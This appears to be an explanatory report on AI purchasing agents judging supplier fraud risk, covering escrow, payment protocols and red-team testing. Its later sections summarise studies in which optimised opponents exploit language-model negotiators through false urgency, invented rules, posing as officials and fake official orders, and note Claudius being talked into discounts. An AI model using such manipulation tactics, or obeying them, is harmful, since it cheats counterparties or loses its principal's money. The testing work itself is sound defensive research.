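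The agent could also use escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive as agreed. Escrow costs $20, and if the supplier is exploitative, the firm still loses $50 in postage and wasted time. If p is the probability that the supplier is exploitative, the average results in dollars are:

Prepay: 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p

Escrow: 80(1 − p) − 70p = 80 − 150p

Refuse: 0

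Refusing scores zero because the firm then takes its outside option and buys elsewhere. Prepaying and escrow are equally good when p is 20 ÷ 950, or 2.1%, which is the escrow fee divided by the loss that escrow prevents. Escrow and refusing are equally good when p is 80 ÷ 150, or 53%. These are the results for the three probabilities from the earlier calculations:

| Probability of exploitative intent | Prepay | Escrow | Refuse | Best choice |
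|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (any new supplier) | $78 | $77 | $0 | Prepay, barely |
| 38% (three warning signs, two with a common cause) | −$318 | $23 | $0 | Escrow |
| 71% (the same signs, treated as independent) | −$681 | −$27 | $0 | Refuse |

An agent that wrongly treated the signs as independent would turn down a deal worth $23 on average. The firm had so few fraud records that it could only place the true probability between 13% and 49%, but escrow is the best choice throughout that range, so a more exact figure wouldn't change the agent's choice.

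For the full order of 100 laptops, the possible losses are 20 times as large. If the escrow fee also rises 20-fold, the thresholds stay the same. If the fee is a flat $20, escrow becomes the better choice once p exceeds about 0.1%, and few suppliers have a record good enough to justify prepaying. Comparing average results suits a firm that makes many deals, but one that couldn't survive a $20,000 loss should use escrow even where prepaying does slightly better on average.

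### Checks, referrals and trial orders

A check is worth doing only if its result could change what the agent does. Suppose calling one more reference would move the probability from 38% to either 50% or 20%. The agent would use escrow in both cases, so it has no reason to make the call.

A more informative check might be a live video call in which a technician picks a few laptops and has the supplier test them. Suppose that 90% of exploitative suppliers and 5% of honest ones would fail this check. Of 100 suppliers, each with a 38% chance of being exploitative, about 63 would pass, and about four of those would be exploitative. The agent would use escrow with those that pass and refuse the rest, including about three honest ones.

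| Probability before the check | Average result without it | Average result with it | Most the firm should pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $78 | $94 | $16 |
| 38% | $23 | $44 | $21 |
| 71% | $0 | $17 | $17 |

If the technician's time costs $20, the call is worthwhile only at 38%. With a trusted supplier at 0.1%, even a perfect check would be worth only $1.

Some checks take so little effort that an agent can run them on every payment. CommBank's *Shaping the Future of Transaction Banking* (2025) reports that the Australian bank's NameCheck tool, which verifies payee details, had prevented over $880 million in mistaken and scam payments since July 2023. The figure combines mistakes and scams, but a payer doesn't need to know which one it is, because they should stop in both cases. NameCheck can't catch a fraudster who opens an account in their own name.

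Checks can also damage goodwill, though perhaps less than businesses fear. In American Banker's *Payment fraud continues to vex consumers and banks*, Suzanne Sando, an analyst at the research firm Javelin, says consumers accept more friction than banks realise because they understand that it protects them. A supplier may be less patient, since the buyer's checks mostly protect the buyer.

Referring the deal to a person is also a check, and its value depends on what the person can find out. If an employee only reads the supplier's messages, and judges them as accurately as the people in Bond and DePaulo's review of lie detection, a verdict of "lying" raises the probability from 38% to 42% and a verdict of "honest" lowers it to 35%, so the agent would use escrow either way. The employee can help more by phoning the finance department about a supposed approval, or by deciding whether the firm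 can wait a week for another supplier. The agent must also refer any deal that goes beyond what the principal has authorised.

A trial order of one laptop limits the first loss to $200. It exposes honest mistakes well, because a mistaken supplier has no reason to choose a better laptop for the trial. But an exploitative supplier can buy a working laptop for $300 and sell it to the firm for $200, losing $100. If the firm then prepays $800 for the other four, the supplier can send broken ones worth $50 each and make $600, for an overall profit of $500. The agent should therefore keep using escrow after a successful trial.

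A spending cap limits losses whether or not the agent suspects anything. But if the cap is $300 for each new supplier, a fraudster who trades under five names can take $1,500, so the firm also needs a limit on the total it has paid in advance to new suppliers.

### Terms that only an honest supplier would accept

The 53% threshold is calculated as if every supplier would accept escrow, but a supplier's reaction to the offer is evidence of its intent. The honest supplier gains $250 by selling five laptops to the firm instead of to a liquidator, so it has a reason to wait a few days for its money. The exploitative supplier knows that its laptops would fail inspection and it wouldn't be paid. Economists call it screening when one side offers terms that lead the other to reveal what it knows.

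Suppose that 90% of honest suppliers and 20% of exploitative ones accept escrow. If the probability of exploitation is 38%, an acceptance lowers it to 12% and a refusal raises it to 83%. The average value of offering escrow rises from $23 to $39 because most exploitative suppliers drop out. At 71%, the offer is worth about $11, so the agent should make it instead of rejecting the supplier outright. Offering escrow is better than rejecting the supplier until the probability reaches 84%.

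The agent still needs to choose the escrow service itself, since a fraudster could suggest a fake one. The exploitative suppliers who accept may be the ones who know how to cheat the inspection, in which case the firm would lose more than $50 to them on average. A refusal doesn't prove bad intent, because a supplier that is closing down may need cash that day.

A deposit can separate the types without delaying payment. The supplier leaves money with a third party and loses it if the laptops don't work. To put off a fraudster but not an honest supplier, the deposit D has to meet two conditions:

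D × (chance that an exploitative supplier loses it) > what that supplier would gain from the fraud

D × (chance that an honest supplier loses it) < what that supplier would gain from the sale

The exploitative supplier would gain $750 by selling five broken laptops at $200 each. A deposit above $750 makes the fraud unprofitable if the supplier is certain to lose it. If inspection catches only half of frauds, the minimum rises to $1,500. If the honest supplier has a 5% chance of losing its deposit by accident, it should accept any deposit below $5,000.

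Requiring a deposit screens for wealth as well as honesty, because poor suppliers may be unable to pay one even when it would be worth their while. The firm could also falsely claim that working laptops are broken and keep both the laptops and the deposit, so the third party has to be independent of both sides.

### Charging for the risk

A business can deal with everyone at a price that covers the expected loss from exploitative counterparties, instead of excluding them. Dealers in financial markets do this when they can't tell which traders know more than they do. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) shows that the risk of trading with better-informed traders alone creates a gap between the price at which a dealer buys (the bid) and sells (the ask), even if the dealer makes no profit on average.

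Suppose an asset is worth either $90 or $110, with equal chance. Ten per cent of traders know which, so they buy if it is worth $110 and sell if it is worth $90. The other 90% buy or sell at random, for reasons such as needing cash.

If the asset is worth $110, the informed 10% of traders and half of the rest ask to buy, which is 55% in total. If it is worth $90, only 45% ask to buy. A request to buy therefore raises the probability of the higher value from 50% to 55%, and the asset's expected value becomes 0.55 × $110 + 0.45 × $90 = $101. By the same reasoning, a request to sell lowers the expected value to $99, so the dealer asks $101 and bids $99.

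In 100 trades, the dealer loses $9 to each of the ten informed traders and gains an average of $1 from each of the other 90, so it breaks even. *Information thermodynamics of financial markets* (2020) explains why competition pushes dealers to this point. Traders would exploit a dealer whose prices lost money on average, and rivals would undercut one whose prices made a profit.

The dealer also learns from each trade. After one customer buys, it would raise its bid to $100 and its ask to about $101.98. According to *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008), the gap between the two prices tends to shrink as trading goes on because the dealer becomes more certain of the asset's value.

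Nakamura (2026), in *The Privacy Subsidy in Glosten-Milgrom*, extends the model to dealers with unreliable information. If μ is the informed share of traders, Δ is the difference between the two possible values, and η is the chance that the dealer sees a purchase as a sale or the reverse, the gap between bid and ask is:

μ(1 − 2η)Δ

With no errors, this gives 10% of $20, or $2, as above. If the dealer misreads 10% of trades, the gap falls to $1.60 and the dealer's side loses an average of 20 cents a trade. Similarly, a purchasing agent with noisy evidence has less reason to demand a discount from any particular supplier but still loses money to the exploitative ones.

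The laptop firm could ask for a discount to cover the risk, but this would drive away honest suppliers. At a 38% probability of exploitation, prepaying breaks even if the five laptops cost $682 instead of $1,000. The honest supplier would turn down $682 because the liquidator would pay $750. The exploitative supplier would accept because its laptops are worth only $250 as scrap.

At any probability above 32%, no price is both high enough for the honest supplier to sell and low enough for the firm to afford to prepay. Financial markets can fail in a similar way. *Time value of extra information against its timely value* (2016) notes that severe information problems can shut down a market in Glosten and Milgrom's model. In the example above, suppose uninformed traders stay away if trading costs them more than $5 each on average. Once more than half of traders are informed, the dealer has to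 charge more than $5 to break even, so the uninformed traders leave and the dealer can't profit from anyone who remains.

The comparison has limits. An exploitative supplier means to gain unfairly, but an informed trader may simply have researched the asset better, and the dealer widens its prices without accusing anyone. A dealer also makes many small trades, so it can recover its losses from the next few customers, which a firm that buys laptops once a year can't do.

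### Limiting the loss without judging intent

The agent may not need to judge intent. A firm that used escrow with every new supplier would make $77 a deal on average, only $1 less than if it prepaid them all. Knowing every supplier's intent for certain would raise the average to $98, which is $21 more than with escrow. A real detector would add less because it makes mistakes.

Cheaper escrow makes this argument stronger. With a fee of $5 and a remaining loss of $10, escrow is the best choice at any probability between 0.5% and 86%, so the agent would use it for suppliers at 2%, 38% and 71%.

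Reversible payments also reduce the agent's need to judge intent. Suppose a card issuer refunds the firm in 80% of frauds, so that a fraud costs $200 on average instead of $1,000. If escrow isn't available, the agent can then prepay when the probability of fraud is as high as 33%, compared with 9% for an irreversible payment. The card issuer or seller still has to cover the refund, and a dishonest buyer could claim one for laptops that work.

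Several new payment protocols, which are shared rules for how programs exchange payment messages, can also limit what an agent spends. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, compared four:

| Protocol | How a payment works | What the checks cover |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | A web server states its price, and the buyer's software replies with a signed payment | Whether the payment is valid before the server gives access |
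| Machine Payments Protocol | A service issues a payment request, accepts a matching credential and returns a receipt | Whether the credential belongs to that request and is still in date |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | The agent pays with a token that carries limited authority | The amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry date |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | The user or the agent signs a record of the purchase and its payment | Whether both match what the user authorised |

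People already use these protocols at scale. Jiang and colleagues cite a report of more than 75 million x402 transactions in a recent 30-day period.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying, and a payment mandate covers how it pays. If the user is present, they approve the exact purchase. Otherwise they approve limits in advance, and the agent signs the final purchase within those limits. For example, the firm might authorise its agent to buy five laptops from any supplier for at most $1,000 in total.

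AP2 treats the shopping agent itself as a potential attacker. It requires deterministic code to check the mandates, even if a language model handles the rest of the conversation. If a supplier talks the agent into spending $5,000, the purchase will still fail the check against a $1,000 limit. Claudius, Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, had no comparable check to stop customers from talking it into giving them discount codes.

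The checks can still have gaps. Jiang and colleagues modelled the four protocols in Tamarin, a program that looks for sequences of messages that break a security rule. They found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies, in which each step was valid but the authorisation, payment and service didn't match. For example, a seller might provide a service before the payment was final. They confirmed ten of them with more concrete demonstrations. The findings show what the protocols allow, but not whether thieves have used the gaps.

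### The banks' warning

On September 22, 2026, six banks published principles for purchases made by AI agents. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) names them as NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB Bank, Capital One and Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The banks said customers were enthusiastic, but the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections.

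According to their report, customers worry that agents will buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to scams, and they don't know who would help them if that happened. The banks also warned that agents might type customers' card details directly into websites, or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. In the laptop example, switching from the card to an irreversible payment would make the average loss from a fraud five times as large, even with the same supplier and price.

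The banks want sellers and buyers to know when a transaction involves an agent, and they want more openness about how agents make decisions. PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026) adds that they want a record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave, and what happened before and after payment. Such a record would help show whether a supplier lied or an agent misread its instructions.

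Banks have a commercial interest in this, since they earn money from payments and may have to refund fraud victims. But they were late to act, as financial technology and payment companies were already moving ahead (Pizzolato, 2026, *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*). Days before Pizzolato's article, Adams (2026), in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, reported that Visa and Mastercard had released products to manage the risks of AI agents. The two companies were also working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol.

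### What these protections miss

Most of this effort goes into checking the buyer's agent, but the laptop firm mainly needs to check the seller. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, says the industry has given far less attention to whether sellers are trustworthy. It reports that PayPal automatically enrolled millions of existing merchants for sales through AI services, treating membership of its platform as a sign of legitimacy. It also says the scam-detection service Ask Silver found fake versions of established British retailers among ChatGPT's recommended shopping results.

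In November 2025, Visa warned that criminals were creating fake customer-service agents to deceive shopping agents, and that malicious transactions started by bots had risen by 25% worldwide (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). That figure covers bots in general, so it doesn't measure how often shopping agents have been cheated.

Under AP2, the merchant is responsible for listing its stock and prices accurately. If the supplier lists broken laptops as working, the mandates can still match and the payment will go through. The firm could use the signed records in a dispute to prove what it ordered and what the supplier offered, but someone outside AP2 would have to decide who is right.

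Spending limits also don't prevent a bad bargain within the limit. If the agent may spend $1,000, a supplier that knows this can charge $1,000 for laptops it would have sold for $800. AP2 doesn't specify how the agent decides what to buy, and a seller can influence that decision before anyone signs a mandate. In Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*, Ginny Fahs, who directs its product research and development, cites studies in which an item's position on a page, or claims written to appeal to language models, swayed agents.

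Escrow protects only the money the third party holds, and only until that party pays the supplier. An inspector who turns each laptop on may not notice a worn battery. If the firm needs the laptops by Monday, a fraud could cost it $800 in lost work even if it recovers the whole payment. With that $800 added to the $50 that escrow already leaves at risk, refusing becomes the better choice once the probability of fraud reaches 8%, rather than 53%. The agent then has to estimate the supplier's intent much more carefully.

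The law may not cover the rest of the loss. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, warns in a paper that agent payments may create new gaps in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which protects consumers' electronic payments. The Act doesn't cover the laptop firm anyway, because it applies to personal accounts. In Britain, The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* describes liability for agents' purchases as unresolved. Its survey of 100 senior finance and risk managers at online retailers found that most were preparing for such purchases, but far fewer felt they had the guidance they needed.

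A firm can rely on escrow and spending limits without judging the supplier's intent when an inspection would reveal the fraud and the payment is most of what it could lose. It must judge intent when the damage would appear later, or when it has to share confidential information or depend on the supplier to meet a deadline. Someone must also judge intent if a dispute depends on whether the supplier lied, though a court or arbitrator will usually have more evidence than the agent had.

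### The costs of false alarms

The thresholds so far ignore the sale an honest supplier loses when the agent turns it away. Out of 10,000 new suppliers, about 63 would show all three warning signs, 24 of them exploitative and 39 honest. If the agent refused them all because it had wrongly calculated a 71% probability of exploitation, the firm would be about $1,450 worse off than if it had used escrow. The 39 honest suppliers would lose $250 each, or $9,750 in total.

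If the firm gave the honest supplier's $250 the same weight as its own gain, using escrow would be better than refusing as long as the probability was below 82.5%. Few firms would give a stranger's interests equal weight, but a marketplace that earns money from both sides has good reason to.

Reporting a supplier to a marketplace can do more harm than refusing to buy. Suppose a report would cost an honest supplier $10,000 in lost business but save other buyers $2,000 if the supplier is exploitative. The report does more good than harm only if the probability of exploitation is above 10,000 ÷ 12,000, or 83%. An agent that put the probability at 71% and refused to buy should therefore not also report the supplier for fraud.

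False alarms are especially unfair when they happen because of a group someone belongs to. Suppose an agent estimates from its records that 5% of new suppliers from one region are exploitative, compared with 1% from another. A supplier from each region shows the same three signs, with a joint likelihood ratio of 30. The agent refuses the first supplier, who has a 61% probability of being exploitative, and uses escrow with the second, whose probability is 23%. It treats them differently only because of their regions, and 39% of the suppliers it refuses in this way would be honest.

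The records may also be wrong. If investigators look into suppliers from one region five times as often, they could find five times as many frauds there even if the true rates were equal.

Even accurate statistics don't make it acceptable to treat a counterparty worse because of race or nationality. US law has given people of every race the same right to make contracts since 1866, and a firm can't justify violating that right by citing average fraud rates. Removing race or nationality from the data may not prevent discrimination, because the language of a supplier's name or the location of its bank can reveal much the same information.

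One remedy is to base the prior on the deal, for example on whether the supplier wants payment in advance, since any supplier can change that. Some unfairness remains, because an honest company that opened last month can't produce a five-year record. Using escrow with all new suppliers is simpler, because the firm doesn't need to estimate how honest any group is. In the laptop example, escrow costs only $1 more per deal than prepaying.

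When two parties deal repeatedly, a false alarm can also lead to retaliation, as in Mahadew and Shock's simulations. How far the retaliation goes depends on how forgiving the parties are.

Suppose that in every round the supplier can deliver well or badly and the buyer can pay on time or late. Each side does the opposite of what it intended 5% of the time. The last column shows how often a buyer would pay on time if its supplier always cheated, apart from any payments before the first bad delivery:

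| Strategy | If both sides use it | Payments on time to a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Stop cooperating for good after one bad move | An accident ends cooperation after about 10 rounds on average | 5% |
| Copy the other side's last move (tit for tat) | Each side behaves well half the time in the long run | 5% |
| Copy the last move, but forgive a third of bad moves | Each side behaves well 87.5% of the time in the long run | 35% |

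The 87.5% is the long-run share of good moves, x. Each side intends to respond well to every good move and to a third of the bad ones, but accidents reverse 5% of its intentions. So x = 0.05 + 0.9 × [x + (1 − x) ÷ 3], which gives x = 0.875.

The unforgiving strategy may deter a cheat that expects future business, but between honest parties it usually ends the relationship within a year of monthly deals. Under tit for tat the relationship lasts longer, but after a single accident the two sides take turns punishing each other for the last punishment. Forgiveness breaks this cycle, but it also means cooperating with a real cheat about a third of the time.

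A purchasing agent can lose less to cheats by forgiving bad deliveries only while the payment is in escrow, when a cheat gains little from another chance. It can also ask the seller what went wrong before it retaliates, which the players in this model can't do.

The wording of a request matters too. An honest supplier has much less reason to resent "We use escrow for every first order" than "We think you may be a fraud", and the first wording protects the firm just as well.

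## Testing whether an agent can be exploited

Before a firm lets an agent spend its money, it can have testers try a list of known tricks on the agent, such as false deadlines, fake credentials and appeals to authority. An agent that resists these tricks as the testers worded them may still be fooled when a fraudster rewords them or comes up with new ones.

In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues prompted a language model with 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from ancient trade routes to Soviet history, to generate about a dozen new bargaining tactics from each. A buyer then tried the tactics on a seller with ten coffee beans, each worth $4 to the seller. GPT-5 never sold at a loss in 1,000 games against a copy of itself without the tactics. When the buyer used them, GPT-5 sold at a loss in 0.5% of games, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2%, and the small model Qwen3-4B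 in 17.1%. The sellers resisted familiar kinds of pressure but sometimes gave in to stories that a person would laugh at, such as an invented treaty limiting the price of coffee.

Even 0.5% may understate the danger, because it is an average over thousands of tactics, most of which failed. A real exploiter would repeat only the ones that worked.

### The worst-case opponent

Game theorists have a measure for this. An agent's exploitability is how much it can lose to an opponent that knows how it plays and responds in the best possible way. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for a game with n players:

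exploitability = (1 ÷ n) × [the sum, over all players, of (the most that player could get by changing only its own strategy − what it gets now)]

The result is zero only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. According to the same paper, an agent can score well in tests against fixed opponents by exploiting their particular flaws, even if it is itself easy to exploit.

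Being predictable makes an agent exploitable. Suppose a supplier gains $500 from a bad delivery if the buyer doesn't inspect it, and loses $3,000 if the buyer does. If the buyer inspects every fifth delivery, a supplier that notices the pattern can cheat on the other four and gain $2,000. If the buyer instead gives each delivery a 20% chance of inspection, each bad delivery costs the supplier $200 on average.

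Language models are bad at this kind of randomness. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models play a game in which each side should choose at random with particular probabilities. In the responses Foster read, models often calculated the right probabilities but then reasoned their way to one option instead of choosing at random. Giving them a random number generator helped, but some seldom used it when it mattered. Foster then used half of each model's decisions to find the opponent's best reply and scored that reply on the other half. Even with the generator available, this opponent earned 4% to 14% more than it would have in equilibrium against four of the six models.

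When Foster told the six models which probabilities to use and gave them a random number generator, they all followed those probabilities closely. A firm that wants random inspections should therefore set the inspection rate itself and use ordinary code to make the random selections.

A computer can find the worst-case opponent exactly in a small game but not in a large one. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an opponent to approximate the worst case. If the trained opponent wins, the agent has a real weakness, but otherwise the agent may be sound or the opponent may have been poorly trained.

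Strong poker programs can still be highly exploitable. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) reports that leading programs, including two that placed second and third in that year's competition, could lose more to an opponent tailored to exploit them than they would by folding every hand.

### An opponent that learns only from profit

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Shouqiao Wang and colleagues applied the idea to agents that bargain in words. The opponent was always GPT-5.2, which began with plain instructions to maximise its own payoff. A search program wrote three variants of each set of instructions, tested each variant in several games against the target model, and kept the four that earned the most. After five rounds, it had tried at most about 60 variants. Nobody labelled any tactic as an attack or specified which tactics the search should use. GPT-5.2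 then used the best variant in 20 new games against the same target.

In their version of the ultimatum game, two players had up to ten turns to split 100 units, and each had costs of 30 if they reached a deal. A deal therefore left 40 to share, or 20 each if they split it evenly. If there was no deal, both got zero. These are the average surpluses:

| Target model | Opponent before the search | Opponent after the search | Target after the search | Target after repair |
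|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

If the opponent's surplus from a deal is above 40, the target has accepted less than its costs and would have done better to walk away. The opponent's surplus averaged more than 40 against five of the six models. GPT-OSS-120B typically accepted 5 of the 100 units, for a net loss of 25.

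GPT-5.2 also lost money, although it looks like an exception. The two sides' averages add up to 26 instead of 40, which implies that they made a deal in about 13 of the 20 games. In those games the opponent gained about 60 on average and GPT-5.2 lost about 20. It walked away more often than the other models, but the deals it accepted were about as bad as theirs.

The other three games went the same way:

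- In a trade, a seller had costs of 40 and the opponent, as buyer, valued the item at 80. Five of the six models sold below cost on average.
- In an auction, two bidders each valued an item at 30 and submitted secret bids, and the winner paid its own bid. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the opponent won for less than 1 on average.
- In a public-goods game, two players could fund a project that cost 100 and was worth 70 to each of them. GPT-OSS-120B paid for the whole project, losing 30, while the opponent paid nothing.

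The search raised the opponent's average surplus against every model in all four games. Wang and colleagues grouped the opponent's messages by tactic. The opponent created urgency, cited rules that didn't exist, invented limits on what it could pay, posed as an official and probed for the target's lowest price. Sometimes it proposed an even split. They conclude that it relied mainly on negotiation rather than on attempts to override the target's instructions, although several of their groups consist of fake official orders, which are hard to distinguish from such attempts.

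Any tester would think to try most of these tactics. Huang and colleagues found that models resisted extreme opening offers and appeals to authority, but tuned versions of both worked here. The comparison is loose because the two projects mostly tested different models. Still, a trick that fails against a model in one wording may well work in another.

### Repairing the agent, and testing the repair

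Wang and colleagues also used the games to improve the targets. They selected games in which a target had lost money although it could have walked away, or, for auctions, games in which the opponent had gained at least 25. They showed these games to the target model, had it write a short list of lessons, and added the list to its instructions. Every model's average surplus in the ultimatum game then rose above zero against the same opponent.

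The repaired models still earned much less than the 20 an even split would have given them. An average of 5 could mean that a model always accepted 35 of the 100 units, or that it got an even split in a quarter of its games and refused the rest. A simpler repair would be to have ordinary code reject any offer below the agent's costs, which would have kept the average from falling below zero without any lessons about tactics. The test also used only the exploitative opponent, so it couldn't show whether the new rules made the models refuse good offers from honest counterparties.

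A real exploiter would adapt to the repair. Wang and colleagues ran the search again on repaired models and mention preliminary evidence that most held up, while a minority of cases needed further rounds of repair. They give no figures, so this evidence is much weaker than the results against the original opponent.

An agent trained to resist a known exploit may still be vulnerable to a variation of it, as earlier work on the board game Go shows. Researchers had found a simple way to beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, by luring it into losing a ring-shaped group of stones. KataGo's developer then added examples of the trick to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) reports that the repaired program never lost to the old attacker. But after further training against the repaired program, the attacker won 92% of games with a slight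 variation on the original trick. This training used only 8% as much computing power as the repair.

Tseng and colleagues then alternated between attacking KataGo and repairing it for nine rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo, still won 81% of its games at one setting, though it won fewer when KataGo searched further ahead. Rules in a language model's instructions may generalise better than KataGo's training did, because the model can apply a written principle to a new case. A firm can test this by searching for new exploits after each repair, and by holding one opponent back from the repairs and testing the agent against it.

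### A good result without recognition

Wang and colleagues judge opponents by outcomes, which makes testing easy because the game calculates the score and nobody has to decide whether a message was deceptive. But the score doesn't distinguish exploitation from hard bargaining, and a target may avoid losses without noticing anything wrong.

In practice, how well an agent understands its counterparty often doesn't match how good a deal it gets. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that models given information about the other side's preferences represented them accurately early in their reasoning, but didn't reliably get better deals. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer agent that was trained on the results of its deals and kept a positive surplus when sellers begged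 or insulted it. It may have recognised the manipulation or learned to ignore everything except the price.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, measured how well models play separately from how well they forecast an opponent's moves. The models played repeated hide-and-seek against programs whose rules the researchers knew, so the researchers could compare a model's forecast of the program's next move with the true probability. Training made the small model Qwen2.5-7B play better against one of these programs, but in a test on six recorded games its forecasts were still less accurate than guessing 50% every time. In another small test, GPT-5.4 chose the best move 67% of the time when it had only the history of the game, and 96% when the researchers also told it what the program believed.

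Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* also scores an agent separately on how much of the available surplus it gets and how carefully it works, for example whether it checks facts and makes counter-offers. In price negotiations, GPT-4.1 was careless and got a poor deal in 95% of tasks. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash negotiated carefully but still got poor deals in about 90%. Outcome scores alone would make all four look much the same, although only GPT-4.1 needs to learn to check facts. Neither score measures whether an agent knew that its counterparty meant to exploit it.

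### Testing the detector itself

To test recognition, testers need counterparties whose goals and knowledge they have set themselves. For the laptop deal, they could write four suppliers that all claim to have fitted new batteries:

| Supplier | Price | What it knows | A good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $300 | The batteries are new | Buy |
| Mistaken | $300 | Its workshop wrongly told it that they are new | Ask for a battery report, without accusing anyone |
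| Hard bargainer | $320 | The batteries are new | Haggle, or buy elsewhere |
| Exploitative | $300 | Its own tests show that they are worn | Use escrow or refuse |

The mistaken and exploitative suppliers make the same claim, so the testers have to plant evidence that the agent can find if it looks, such as the workshop's invoice or an older listing in which the exploitative supplier admits the batteries are worn. The agent should state a probability of exploitation before it decides what to do, so that the testers can score its judgement separately from its decision.

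Tests also have to exclude accidental clues to which suppliers are exploitative. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on programs that detect lies in text. About a quarter of the reports used a collection of genuine reviews from TripAdvisor and fake ones by paid online workers. A program could do well on this collection by learning to tell the two groups' writing styles apart. The laptop test would have the same flaw if one language model wrote all the exploitative suppliers' messages and another wrote all the honest ones.

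Some of the exploitative suppliers should use tactics that the detector's designers have never seen. If the designers worked with false deadlines and fake references, changing the wording of a deadline isn't enough. Loconte and colleagues found that programs lost nearly five percentage points of accuracy on average when tested on a different dataset, and they cite cases where accuracy fell to the level of guessing when the subject changed. Only 24% of the programs had been tested this way. Testers can also run a profit-driven search against the agent and its detector together, keeping only the tactics that make money without triggering the detector.

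### From error rates to real alarms

The test should count missed exploiters and false alarms separately. Suppose a detector catches 90% of exploiters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. In 10,000 deals of which 2% involve an exploiter, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or 27%, are correct. In a staged test with 100 exploiters and 100 others, the same detector would raise 95 alarms, of which 90 would be correct. Its overall accuracy in the 10,000 deals is 94.9%, lower than the 98% that a detector would achieve by never raising an alarm. Loconte and colleagues found a similar problem in the programs they reviewed. When 90% of the statements were of one kind, the programs were right about 84% of the time, less often than if they had always guessed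 the more common kind.

Catching all 200 exploiters would raise the share of correct alarms only from 27% to 29%. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise that share to 65%.

That false-alarm rate depends on who the other 9,800 suppliers are. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 2% of 8,000 ordinary honest suppliers, 15% of 1,000 hard bargainers and 22.5% of 800 mistaken suppliers. That makes 160, 150 and 180 false alarms, or 490 in total, which is a rate of 5%. A test that left out the bargainers and the mistaken suppliers would give a rate of only 2%.

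A detector whose alarms are usually false can still be worth having if the agent responds mildly to them. In the five-laptop deal, the firm earned $78 on average by paying every new supplier in advance and $77 by always using escrow. If it used escrow only for flagged suppliers and paid the rest in advance, it would earn about $94. If it refused the flagged suppliers instead, it would earn $91, and 490 innocent suppliers would each lose a sale worth $250 to them.

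### Scoring the probabilities

The agent's estimates of how likely each supplier is to exploit it should be calibrated. Testers can check this by grouping suppliers with similar estimates and comparing the average estimate in each group with the share of suppliers that were exploitative.

The Brier score, which Xie and colleagues used for some of their forecasts, measures both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for an exploiter and 0 for anyone else, so lower is better. Someone who gave every supplier a 2% probability would score 0.0196. If the detector above gave flagged suppliers 27% and the others 0.2%, it would score about 0.015. If it flagged the same suppliers but gave them 90% instead, it would score about 0.042, which is worse than giving every supplier 2%.

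A test with a realistic share of exploitative suppliers has to be large. If they account for 2% of deals, a test of 1,000 deals would include only about 20, and a detector that caught 18 of those might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Staging equal numbers of exploitative and other suppliers is more efficient. The tester can measure the rates of missed exploiters and false alarms, then use them to calculate how the detector would perform if 2% of deals were exploitative. The results of the calibration check also need to be adjusted to the 2% rate.

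### Why real deals are hard to label

Staged suppliers may behave differently from real ones, so a firm would also like to test its detector on past deals. To do this, someone has to decide which suppliers meant to exploit the firm. A refund or complaint shows that something went wrong, but it doesn't show whether the supplier knew. The test would also count a correct alarm as a false one if the fraud was never discovered.

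Researchers who study human lies have the same difficulty. Only 12% of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used verifiable statements. Another 38% relied on participants to lie or tell the truth as instructed, and 26% used things like court verdicts or other people's impressions to infer who had lied. Researchers tend to be less certain who lied in realistic cases than in artificial ones.

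Dishonest sellers may also manipulate the records, for example by filing false complaints against rivals. Ankile, Ferreira and Parkes argue in *I See You! Robust Measurement of Adversarial Behavior* for measures of manipulation that are themselves hard to manipulate. They tested one on Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange.

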